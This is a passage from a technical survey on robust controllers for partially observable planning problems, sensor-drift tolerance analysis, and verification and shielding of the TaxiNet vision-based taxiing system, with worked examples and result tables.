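and the memory update has the same form, so the controller learns what to remember and how to act at the same time. The algorithm finds the worst POMDP for the current controller, takes ten gradient steps that improve the controller on it, and looks for the worst POMDP again. Improving the controller on one model can harm it on another, so the robust value does not rise steadily, and the algorithm keeps the best controller it has seen.

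Checking 100,000 models separately would take too long, but most of them differ in only a few transitions. RFPG merges all transitions that are identical across models, so the verification program PAYNT can rule out whole groups of models at once and return the exact worst case.

The experiments compared RFPG with ordinary solvers, which received ten randomly chosen models because they could not handle the full sets. Some solved each of the ten models separately and kept the most robust result. Others treated the model's identity as a hidden part of the state, weighted the ten models equally, and so optimised the average. The table gives each method's robust value on the full set after an hour of computing, as a fraction of RFPG's, so values below 1 are worse than RFPG's.

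| Problem | Models | Best ordinary solver | RFPG with the same ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network scheduling | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoiding patrols | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Mars rover tasks | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five obstacles on an 8 × 8 grid | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management of a device | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

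With few models, ordinary solvers did about as well as RFPG or better, since ten random models represent a small set quite well. (The two values for avoiding patrols have standard errors of about 0.4, so they do not show a real difference.) With thousands of models, RFPG was clearly ahead. The final column also shows its advantage on the last problem, where even when RFPG was given only ten models, its controller performed far better on the other 131,000 than the ordinary solvers' controllers did.

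Training on a random model in each round, as in domain randomization, worked nearly as well as RFPG on network scheduling. On power management it gave much lower values, which also fluctuated widely during training. A random draw from 131,000 models rarely picks one of the few that would defeat the current controller.

### Controllers extracted from deep reinforcement learning

RFPG computes exact gradients over all combinations of states and memory nodes, which becomes too slow when a model has tens of thousands of states. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead search for controllers with deep reinforcement learning, which needs only simulated runs, and then use the model to check the result.

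The Lexpop system trains a recurrent network with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The network's memory can take infinitely many states, so nobody can calculate the exact value of its policy in the model. Lexpop therefore records what the network does and builds a finite-state controller that behaves similarly. It can do this with Alergia, an existing algorithm that arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges branches whose continuations do not differ statistically. Alternatively, it can train a second neural network to predict the first one's actions, forcing the second network's memory towards one of a chosen number of nodes. Lexpop then converts this second network into a controller, node by node.

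For a hidden-model POMDP, PAYNT then finds the worst model for the extracted controller, and Lexpop adds that model to a collection. Lexpop trains on the whole collection in the next round, while RFPG trains only on the latest worst case. The guarantee applies only to the extracted controller, so one would have to install that controller instead of the network.

On single POMDPs, Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that uses the model directly, and gave each about half an hour. In a drone problem with 520,000 states, Lexpop's controllers reached the goal with probability 0.58 and SAYNT's with probability 0.40. On an enlarged version of Evade, the probabilities were about 0.84 and 0.58. SAYNT did better on a smaller rock-collecting problem, scoring −36.9 against Lexpop's −48.7.

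The next table compares robust values on hidden-model problems after one hour, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. Higher values are better, and the Lexpop values come from the second extraction technique.

| Problem | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover tasks | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Five obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205.1 | −218.3 |
| Network scheduling | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
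| Avoiding patrols | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.2 | −163.2 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding patrols, large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.4 | −170.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.8 | −86.9 |

RFPG does better on the two smallest models and Lexpop on the rest. The huge differences for the drone and the moving obstacles arise partly because Hudák and colleagues had to restrict RFPG to a single memory node on those models. With more nodes, it could not finish even its first round within the hour.

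Extracting a controller loses some performance, and the loss grows with the difficulty of the problem. A controller for a hidden-model POMDP must track both the state and which model applies, and a handful of nodes may not be enough. On the large patrol problem, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the second network a continuous memory instead of a fixed number of nodes, it matched the original, so the loss came from limited memory rather than poor imitation. More nodes would narrow the gap, but each one enlarges the model that the verification program has to check.

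## How much sensor drift a finished policy can tolerate

Robust planning looks for a controller that performs well everywhere inside given intervals, but often nobody can supply those intervals. An engineer may know that a camera's calibration will drift but not how far. In April 2026, Kraske and colleagues instead started from a finished policy and the loss of value its designer will accept, and computed how wrong the observation model can be before the loss exceeds that limit. The result is a single number, analogous to an actuator's gain margin, that the designer can compare with what is known about the sensor.

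The analysis works for any policy expressed as a finite-state controller, whether a solver computed it or a person wrote it by hand. One motivating case is ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, whose policy relies on an approximate observation model and the QMDP method.

### The largest permitted deviation

Let $O$ be the nominal observation model and $\Delta$ the permitted loss. Another observation model $O'$ lies within a deviation $\delta$ if no probability differs by more than that amount:

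$$|O'(s',a,o)-O(s',a,o)|\le\delta\quad\text{for all } s',a,o.$$

For each state and action the probabilities in $O'$ must add up to 1. Observations that $O$ rules out stay impossible, and possible ones keep at least a small probability $\epsilon_p$, which is 0 or 0.01 in the experiments. The policy observation robustness problem is to find

$$\delta^*=\max\big\{\delta\in[0,1]:\ V^\pi_{O}-V^\pi_{O'}\le\Delta\ \text{ for every } O' \text{ within } \delta\big\}.$$

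The guarantee holds even if all the probabilities shift at once, each in its most harmful direction. For example, if a policy for the tiger problem assumes an 85% accurate sensor and has $\delta^*=0.05$, the guarantee covers every accuracy from 80% to 90%, even if the accuracy differs between the two doors.

### Fixed and changing deviations

The definition leaves open whether the deviation stays the same during a run. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, illustrate the choice with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes it drift with a probability that changes from moment to moment. They call nature "sticky" if it must keep to its first choice of probabilities. In an intermediate case, a town may try several positions for the monitors that detect drones in a no-fly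 zone, then leave them in place.

As in the storm problem, the choice makes no difference in robust MDPs with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets. The agent needs no memory in these MDPs, so the probabilities that are worst on its first visit to a state are also worst on every later visit.

This argument fails once the agent has memory. In an example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent first receives one of two equally likely signals and then chooses between two actions. An unknown probability $q$, between 0.1 and 0.9, affects the reward after both signals. If $q$ is fixed, the agent can choose its behaviour so that any reward lost to a lower $q$ after the first signal is regained after the second, which guarantees an expected reward of 66⅔. If nature can change $q$ after seeing the signal, it sets $q$ to 0.1 after the first and ⅓ after the second, and the agent can guarantee only 65½. The uncertainty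 set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, so rectangularity alone does not make the two assumptions equivalent.

Published algorithms have sometimes mixed these two assumptions. Bovy and colleagues point out that a 2018 method by Soroush Saghafian defines its problem with one fixed, unknown model but computes its solution as if nature could choose a new model at every step.

Kraske and colleagues treat a sticky version, in which the deviation depends only on the state and the action, and a non-sticky version, in which it may also depend on the whole history of actions and observations. A camera knocked out of alignment before the mission fits the sticky version. If the calibration drifts during the mission, only the non-sticky guarantee strictly covers it, because the history also records how much time has passed. The non-sticky radius is never larger than the sticky one, so it is safe to use in both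 cases.

### Robust Interval Search

The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, has an outer loop that proposes values of $\delta$ and an inner calculation that finds the policy's worst-case value for each $\delta$.

The outer loop searches for the largest tolerable $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the interval between a $\delta$ that passes and one that fails. This works because a larger $\delta$ leaves nature all its earlier options and adds new ones, so the worst value never rises as $\delta$ grows. A policy that fails at one $\delta$ therefore fails at every larger one. A $\delta$ whose loss exactly equals the permitted loss passes, and the search continues upward from there. Ordinary bisection would stop at that point and might miss a larger $\delta$ with the same loss. If $\delta=1$ passes, the answer is 1.

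The inner calculation combines the policy with the model. Let $a_n$ be the action that the controller takes in memory node $n$. Treating each pair $(s,n)$ as one state, as in the earlier evaluation of robust controllers, gives a process without choices called the product Markov chain:

$$\Pr\big((s',n')\mid(s,n)\big)=T(s,a_n,s')\sum_{o:\,n\to n'}O(s',a_n,o).$$

The sum runs over the observations that move the controller from $n$ to $n'$. If the observation model is known, one can calculate the policy's value exactly from this chain, without simulation.

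Putting intervals on these combined probabilities and applying the interval backups from the storm problem gives nature too much freedom, because the backups only require the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each, and a sensor then identifies the state with an accuracy of 90%, give or take 10 percentage points. For each state, the probability of reaching it and reading it correctly lies between 0.40 and 0.50, and the probability of reaching it and misreading it lies between 0 and 0.10. Nature could choose 0.50 and 0.10 for state 1 and 0.40 and 0 for state 2, which add up to 1. State 1 would then occur 60% of the time instead of the specified 50%, and the probabilities of the readings in state 1 would add up to 1.2.

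Kraske and colleagues avoid this with the two-step interval Markov chain, which splits each time step in two. In the first half, the state changes according to the fixed probabilities in $T$. In the second half, the controller receives its observation and changes its node, with probabilities from the intervals. The probabilities in each half must add up to 1 separately, so nature can choose only valid observation models. To leave the value unchanged, they count rewards only in the first half and discount each half-step by $\sqrt\gamma$.

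Two histories that end in the same state and the same memory node have the same future, so nature's worst choice is the same for both. Kraske and colleagues prove that, even when nature can react to infinitely many histories, it is enough to let the deviation depend on the node (and, in a run of limited length, on the number of steps left). A linear program then gives the worst value in time polynomial in the size of the chain.

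The sticky version is harder because the same unknown probability appears in many places in the chain and must have the same value in each. Checking whether a given $\delta$ is safe is NP-hard, and the best upper bound on the time grows exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities. In practice the algorithm uses parameter lifting, an existing technique that first lets each occurrence vary separately, which gives a bound that may be too pessimistic. It then divides the range of the unknown probabilities into smaller regions and repeats the calculation until the bound is tight enough.

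### A worked search

A small test problem shows both versions. A rover must drive through a corridor of sand or take a detour. It can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular grains, but it gets stuck in the other two combinations of size and texture. All four combinations are equally likely. The reward is 1 for crossing, 0.9 for taking the detour and 0 for getting stuck. The rover measures grain size and then texture, each with 99% accuracy, and enters the corridor if the two readings indicate sand it can cross.

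It decides correctly if both readings are right, and also if both are wrong, because two errors cancel out. (Large, smooth grains misread as small and angular still count as passable.) If each reading is wrong with probability $e$, the policy's value is

$$0.45+0.5\,\big[(1-e)^2+e^2\big]=0.95-e+e^2 .$$

With $e=0.01$ this gives 0.9401. If the designer accepts a loss of 10%, the value must stay at or above 0.8461.

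A fixed deviation does the most harm by raising both error rates to $e=0.01+\delta$, as long as this is below one half. A nature that can react does better. After a wrong size reading it keeps the texture reading as accurate as it can, so that a second error does not repair the first. With $\epsilon_p=0.01$, an error rate of 1% remains, and the worst value is

$$0.45+0.5\,\big[(1-e)^2+0.01e\big]=0.95-0.995e+0.5e^2 .$$

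Both versions fail at $\delta=1$, so the search begins in the middle.

| Test | $\delta$ | Worst value, non-sticky | Worst value, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5726 (fails) | 0.6951 (fails) |
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.7251 (fails) | 0.7576 (fails) |
| 3 | 0.1250 | 0.8248 (fails) | 0.8332 (fails) |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.8805 (passes) | 0.8828 (passes) |
| 5 | 0.0938 | 0.8522 (passes) | 0.8570 (passes) |
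| 6 | 0.1094 | 0.8383 (fails) | 0.8449 (fails) |
| 7 | 0.1016 | 0.8452 (fails) | 0.8509 (passes) |

The two searches diverge at the seventh test. The non-sticky search converges to 0.1006 and the sticky one to 0.1078, the values Kraske and colleagues report. The accuracy of each measurement can thus fall from 99% to about 88.9% if the errors can depend on the history, and to about 88.2% if they cannot. Narrowing the search interval to one ten-millionth, the tolerance used in most of the experiments, takes 24 halvings.

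### Tolerance and computing time on standard problems

The permitted deviation differs greatly between problems. The table gives non-sticky results for the tiger problem, a problem in which a parent must infer from crying whether a baby is hungry, and RockSample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect.

| Permitted loss | Tiger | Crying baby | RockSample, 5 × 5 grid |
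|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 0.4980 | 1 |

In RockSample, sensor error can reduce the value by at most 34.8%, because the rover also earns a reward for leaving the grid, which it can do without the sensor. The tiger policy loses 5% of its value if sensor accuracy drops from 85% to 84.7%. An engineer would need about 50,000 trials to establish with 95% confidence that a sensor is within 0.3 percentage points of its nominal accuracy. A designer who sees this figure will probably choose a policy that listens longer.

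Kraske and colleagues checked these results by drawing at least 100,000 random models from the extremes of each permitted set. None caused a larger loss than the calculated worst case. Random models with a fixed deviation reached the same losses, so the non-sticky guarantee was not overly conservative on these three problems.

The next table shows how long the search took on larger RockSample grids, for a permitted loss of 10%. The sticky times cover only the inner solver and a run of 35 steps, while the non-sticky times are for an unlimited run.

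| Grid | States of the POMDP | States of the two-step chain | Non-sticky | Sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 73 | 1,899 | 1.4 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 801 | 33,643 | 1.7 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 7 × 7 | 6,273 | 376,381 | 6 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 8 × 8 | 16,385 | 1,540,191 | 31 minutes | not reported |

The sticky version is limited more by the number of unknown probabilities than by the number of states. The solver could reduce each RockSample model to two unknown probabilities that affect the value. A tiger problem with a six-step horizon has only 14 states but ten such probabilities, and the sticky search ran out of memory on it, while the non-sticky search took about a hundredth of a second.

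On the tiger problems that both the sticky and non-sticky searches could solve, their answers agreed to four decimal places. Kraske and colleagues found the answers close in many other cases and do not yet know why. It therefore makes sense to run the fast non-sticky search first. The slow sticky search is worth running only if the first answer is too small and the designer has reason to expect the sensor's error to stay constant.

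### Rovers, cancer tests and factory inspection

The full rover problem uses a grid of 3 by 5 cells. For a permitted loss of 20%, the search returned $\delta=0.2$, which means measurement accuracy can fall from 99% to 79%. Kraske and colleagues then simulated 10,000 runs under the worst model to see where the loss came from. When the corridor was passable, the rover took the detour more often but still reached its target. Almost all the loss came from runs in which a wrong reading led the rover into an impassable corridor. A designer could therefore require stronger evidence before the rover enters the sand.

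The second case is a simplified model of cancer screening. The test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. The policy, which waits at least four periods before each test, achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years under the nominal model. The permitted deviation rises with the permitted loss and reaches 1 at a loss of about 48 years. The policy therefore keeps about half of its value even if the test results are as misleading as possible.

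The third case compares two policies for inspecting factory parts, half of which are defective. One is designed for a machine with 99% accuracy and the other for a machine with 90.234% accuracy. Each lets through about one defective part in 100 on its own machine, so their nominal error rates give no reason to prefer either. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerates considerably more measurement error, unless the designer would accept even the worst possible outcome. The flexible-aircraft controllers also had similar returns but very different stability margins. In the inspection case, the designer can measure the difference in tolerance before choosing a policy.

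### What the radius leaves out

The analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are correct. If the sand is more slippery than the model assumes, or a tumour grows faster, the policy can lose more than the permitted amount even when the sensor error stays well within its radius. The analysis does not show how sensor error and model error would combine.

A single radius also covers every observation in every state. One very sensitive probability can make $\delta^*$ small even if the policy hardly depends on the others, and the result does not identify which one is responsible. The radius also measures absolute deviation, so a deviation of 0.05 is minor for the cancer test's 20% rate of missed early cancers but doubles the 5% rate of false alarms. Kraske and colleagues list a breakdown by individual probabilities as future work.

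Impossible observations have to stay impossible because designers and solvers usually specify what a controller does only after observations that can occur in the nominal model, so its response to any other is undefined. But this rule makes the search uninformative for policies that assume a perfect sensor, which are among those that Kraske and colleagues want to check. If the nominal model gives the correct reading a probability of 1, every wrong reading has probability 0 and must keep it. No deviation is then possible, and the search returns $\delta^*=1$, the best possible score, for a policy that may fail at the first misreading. To get a meaningful answer, the designer has to give every plausible misreading a small nominal probability and specify how the controller responds to it.

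The two-step chain needs similar care when a sensor has many possible readings. In Kraske and colleagues' definition, the probability of each move from one memory node to another may change by at most $\delta$. If two readings lead to one node and two others lead to another, shifting each reading's probability by $\delta$ can shift the probability of each move by $2\delta$. The intervals would then be too narrow and the certified radius too large. Giving each reading its own transition avoids this error, which does not occur when there are only two possible readings, as in the tiger, rover and inspection problems.

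## TaxiNet: a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network's reading of the camera

The search for the largest tolerable sensor drift starts from a nominal observation model. An engineer can write one down for a rover's grain-size sensor, but this is much harder for a camera whose images pass through a neural network, because nobody can list all the images a situation may produce or predict which ones the network will misread. Boeing's experimental system for guiding aircraft along taxiways has this problem, and several research groups have used it to test ways of building the observation model from measured errors.

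The system's perception component, TaxiNet, is a neural network with 24 layers. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's offset (its distance from the centreline in metres) and its heading (the angle between its direction and the centreline). A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The system fails if the offset exceeds 8 metres, which puts the aircraft off the taxiway, or if the heading exceeds 35°, which would make it difficult to manoeuvre back.

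### A table in place of the camera and the network

A direct proof of safety would need a mathematical description of everything the camera might see from each position, including the effects of weather, shadows and dirt on the lens. It would then have to follow each image, a list of 216,000 numbers, through the network, the controller and the aircraft's movement to the next image. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that verification tools are difficult to scale to individual pixels, particularly when the network's output affects its next input. Some researchers replace the camera with a geometric model or a second network that generates images, but the proof then covers only the images that the replacement can produce.

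In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced both the camera and the network in the analysis with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. The table's size depends on the number of possible answers, not on the number of pixels or network parameters. Building it only requires running the network on labelled images.

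They divided the offset into five bands 3.2 metres wide and the heading into three bands of about 23° each, which gives 15 combinations. On 11,108 images supplied by Boeing, TaxiNet put the offset in the correct band 62.39% of the time and the heading 69.99% of the time. Its average errors were 1.185 metres and 7.86°, each about a third of a band's width, so it often picked a neighbouring band. The table shows the counts for the heading.

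| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives an estimate of the observation model. If $C(s,y)$ is the number of images with true state $s$ that the network read as $y$, the probability of reading $y$ in state $s$ is

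$$\alpha(s,y)=\frac{C(s,y)}{\sum_{y'}C(s,y')}.$$

### From the table to a probability of failure

The controller and the aircraft's movement contain no chance in this model. The controller $g$ turns a reading $y$ into a command (straight on, left or right), and the dynamics $f$ turn the current state and the command into the next state. All the randomness comes from the readings, so the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the total probability of the readings that lead there:

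$$P(s,s')=\sum_{y:\,f(s,g(y))=s'}\alpha(s,y).$$

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight. The network reads the heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, as "left" with probability 0.304, and as "right" with probability 0.021. If it also reads the offset correctly, the controller steers straight on in the first case, turns right in the second to correct a heading error that does not exist, and turns left in the third. The network can also misread the offset, which the model treats as a separate random event. Over all 15 combinations of readings, the controller steers straight on with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and turns left with probability 0.12, so the aircraft receives a wrong command 39% of the time.

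Most of these wrong commands are right turns, which leave the aircraft heading right, the heading that TaxiNet recognises worst. It reads "straight" in 38% of those cases and "left" in 11%. A reading of "left" can make the controller turn right again, which takes the heading past the limit. The overall accuracy of 69.99% does not show this connection between errors, because it does not account for their order.

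The result is a Markov chain, like the one in the sensor-drift analysis. A probabilistic model checker is a program that computes the exact probability of an event in such a chain. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ moves from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already a failure, and for the other states $p_0(s)=0$ and

$$p_{k+1}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,p_k(s').$$

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second for their longest horizon. In their published model, an aircraft that starts from the ideal position and makes three moves has about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and about a 1.7% chance of turning too far. They consider short runs sufficient because a separate planning layer sets waypoints, and the system only has to steer from one to the next.

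These figures were calculated as if the measured frequencies were exact. To allow for the limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the program FACT. It replaces each frequency with an unknown parameter and uses the counts to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of failure. For three moves and confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals stayed below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. For longer runs, the calculation did not finish within two hours.

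It also left out every misreading that did not occur in the data. TaxiNet read none of the 2,101 left-heading images as "right", but the true error rate could still be up to about 0.18% at 95% confidence. Leaving out one such misreading has a small effect, but a certificate should cover it.

### Rejecting doubtful images

If some misreadings can be detected from neuron values, a system can discard the affected images before the controller acts on them. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules that use the values of individual neurons to predict an offset error of more than 1 metre or a heading error of more than 5°. One rule combines eight conditions on neurons in the last layers. Testing the conditions takes little extra computation because the network already computes these values.

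Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it hands control to the pilot or another fallback. To model this, Păsăreanu and colleagues built new confusion matrices from the images that passed and added the retries to the Markov chain. In the three-move run, the check cuts the probability of leaving the taxiway from about 0.9% to 0.4% and the probability of turning too far from about 1.7% to 0.8%.

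They found that the system would very rarely have to hand control to the pilot. This assumes that each new image has an independent 82.1% chance of passing, so the probability of five failures in a row is 0.179⁵, or about 0.02%. In practice, an image taken a moment later shows almost the same scene in the same light. If glare caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the second too, so the pilot may have to take over much more often.

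### Bright and dark images

The whole chain relies on the same assumption, since it draws each reading independently from the row for the current state. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that, for this to hold, the test images must be independent samples from the operating conditions, and those conditions must not change over time. They leave relaxing these assumptions to later research.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed that the assumptions can fail badly. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark and found that heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. Among images taken on the centreline with a straight heading, TaxiNet read both position and heading correctly for 964 bright images and misread only the heading as "left" for 44. For dark images, the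 counts were 499 and 621.

A confidence interval does not show this. The 95% interval for the 67.5% accuracy on 7,035 images of a straight heading is only about 66.4% to 68.6%, but it describes the average over these images, not accuracy under the conditions of a particular journey.

Dark conditions also persist from one image to the next, so errors come in runs. The two heading accuracies average to 69.99% if about 43% of the images are bright. With independent errors, the probability of misreading the heading five times in a row would be 0.30⁵, or 0.24%. If instead about 43% of journeys are entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the probability is about 0.57 × 0.46⁵, or 1.2%. This is about five times as high, even though the overall accuracy is unchanged and errors are still independent within each journey.

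### Combining guarantees when the light changes

Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate confusion matrix and Markov chain for each lighting condition. They call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios of 20 steps each, for three sets of starting positions. In each column, the aircraft starts in the stated set with a probability of at least 90%, and the remaining 10% can fall on the worst possible state. In the "pooled" row, the light varies at random from step to step, as it does implicitly in a single matrix for all images.

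| Light in the two scenarios | Centred and straight | Within 4.8 m, any heading | Far right, any heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The pooled figure of 0.307 is a reasonable average, since at most about 33% of journeys would fail if 43% were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout. But an operator who relied on it would reject the system for daytime use, where the risk is 3%, and underestimate the risk in the dark by almost half. The order of the scenarios also matters, especially when the initial heading may be wrong, because an aircraft that starts in good light can correct its heading before darkness falls, while one that starts in the dark may leave the taxiway before the light improves.

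To combine scenarios, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. The entry $A(s,s')$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and ending in $s'$ without having failed, and $b(s)$ is the probability of failing along the way. Two scenarios in sequence have the summary

$$(A_1A_2,\; b_1+A_1b_2).$$

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, with probability $b_1$, or survive it, arrive in some state and fail in the second. Computing the summaries for this case took about 80 seconds. After that, analysing any sequence of bright and dark periods requires only matrix multiplication, and the answer is exact for the model.

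If nobody knows in advance how often the light will change, there is no single sequence to calculate. Watson and colleagues then look for a condition on the probabilities of the states that, if it holds at the start of any scenario, also holds at the end for the aircraft that have not failed. If every scenario that starts under this condition fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

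$$1-(1-\epsilon)^k .$$

In a small example with two states, a scenario fails with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.1 from the other. The condition is that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start then fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Watson and colleagues give a bound of 0.15, which is slightly too low. Runs that survive the scenario always satisfy the condition again, so the 0.17 bound also applies to the next scenario. For two scenarios, the rule gives a bound of 31.1%, and the exact worst case is 30.1%.

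For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark periods, the smallest $\epsilon$ they report is 0.306. The resulting upper bound on the risk is 52% after two periods and 84% after five, which is too high to support any use of the system. In bright light alone, they proved an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 from suitable starting positions, which limits the risk to 9.6% after ten periods.

The other case is a simulated model race car with a laser scanner, whose scenarios are left turns, right turns and straights. From a good start, the car fails with probability 0.069 on four right turns and 0.338 on four left turns, and provably never fails on any number of straights. Given these results, an engineer could allow the car on clockwise circuits and prioritize improving its left turns.

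The method needs someone to identify the relevant conditions and collect images for each. Two matrices do not cover dusk, and the method still treats readings within each scenario as independent from one image to the next. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the exact probabilities at face value because they come from highly simplified models.

One of these simplifications is that the model gives every aircraft in the same band the same error rates. An aircraft at 11° is much more likely to receive a wrong heading band than one at 0°, because the "straight" band ends at 11.67°. If the controller tends to hold the aircraft near the edge of a band, the measured average error rate for that band is too low. Matthew Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both this mismatch and the sampling error. They use logistic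 regression to estimate how the detection rate changes within each band, and widen the probability intervals accordingly. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting interval model does not overstate the system's safety. In driving-simulator tests of an automatic emergency brake with the object detector YOLO11, their safety estimates were conservative, while those from simpler methods were not.

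### Choosing safe actions with uncertain error rates

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use the confusion matrix to block a reinforcement learning agent's unsafe actions while the system runs, whereas the work described so far used it to evaluate a finished system. They replace each frequency from the TaxiNet data with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval that is valid for any number of samples and allows for errors that never occurred in the data.

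Their program, called a shield, starts from a list of the actions that would be safe in each true state. Since the agent does not see the true state, the shield keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state and updates these limits after every reading. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability $\beta$ under every probability distribution within the limits. If the shield blocks the agent's choice, it substitutes a random permitted action. If no action is permitted, the run is stuck.

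An example with two states shows the difference from an ordinary belief. Suppose the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The current reading occurs with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. With the middle values, the new probability of state 1 is 0.73. The lowest value compatible with the intervals is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx0.54 .$$

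If an action is safe only in state 1 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a shield that uses the middle values permits it, but the interval shield blocks it.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on TaxiNet in 200 runs of up to 20 steps, with each shield set to the threshold that gave the fewest failures. The error rates came either from a random model within the intervals or from a particularly harmful one found by a search.

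| Shield | Random model: failed / stuck / safe | Harmful model: failed / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|
| Single belief from measured frequencies | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 37.5% / 14% / 48.5% |
| Limits on all beliefs | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 27% / 34.5% / 38.5% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 34.5% / 22% / 43.5% |

The interval shield reduced failures by about ten percentage points in both cases. Under the harmful model, it also completed fewer runs than the shield with a single belief. That trade is worthwhile for an aircraft that can stop on the taxiway and call for help, but not for one that must keep moving. With 200 runs per entry, differences of a few points may be due to chance. A shield that used only the latest image cut failures to 8.5% under the random model, but it got stuck in all the other runs, so remembering earlier readings is useful.

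The guarantee is much weaker than the results. For TaxiNet, a run of $H$ steps is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least $\beta^H$, provided that the intervals contain the true error rates and the shield always has an action to permit. Even at $\beta = 0.95$, the strictest threshold tested, this bound is only 36% for 20 steps. The computation was practical for the 16 states of TaxiNet and for a problem with 50 states, but not for problems with 82 and 344 states.

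Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways in which operation can differ from the test data. First, a new policy may take the aircraft to other positions, such as further from the centreline. This changes the overall accuracy but not the rows of the confusion matrix, since each row describes a single true state. However, a new policy can still shift the average within a band, as in the example of the aircraft at 11°. Second, a change in the light alters the rows. The intervals cover such a change only if it is no larger than the sampling error they were built for, and the difference between bright and dark images is far larger.

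### Bounds on the size of the error

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to construct a set of values that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 95%, instead of estimating the probability of each reading. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the recorded cases and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new policy can violate this condition by visiting different states.

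Scarbro and Mangal compared their shields with a conformal shield on another set of TaxiNet readings. With the conformal shield at its safest setting, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck, compared with 32% and 46% with the interval shield. At the settings that completed the most runs, 25% of runs were completed with the conformal shield and 38% with the single-belief shield.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the idea to entire journeys. Its test problem is a car with a weak engine that has to climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. The method divides the states into regions, three in one example, and uses 1,500 recorded journeys to find an error limit for each region. With 95% probability, all the errors of a new journey stay within these limits. A separate program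 then calculates every position the car can reach if the errors stay within them.

Because the 95% applies to the whole journey, errors in different frames may depend on one another, which the confusion-matrix models do not allow. Setting a separate limit for each region also avoids applying the largest error everywhere. In the earlier study from February 2025, these regional limits produced significantly smaller sets of reachable positions than limits that varied only with time.

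## Simulated robots and Atari agents given falsified observations

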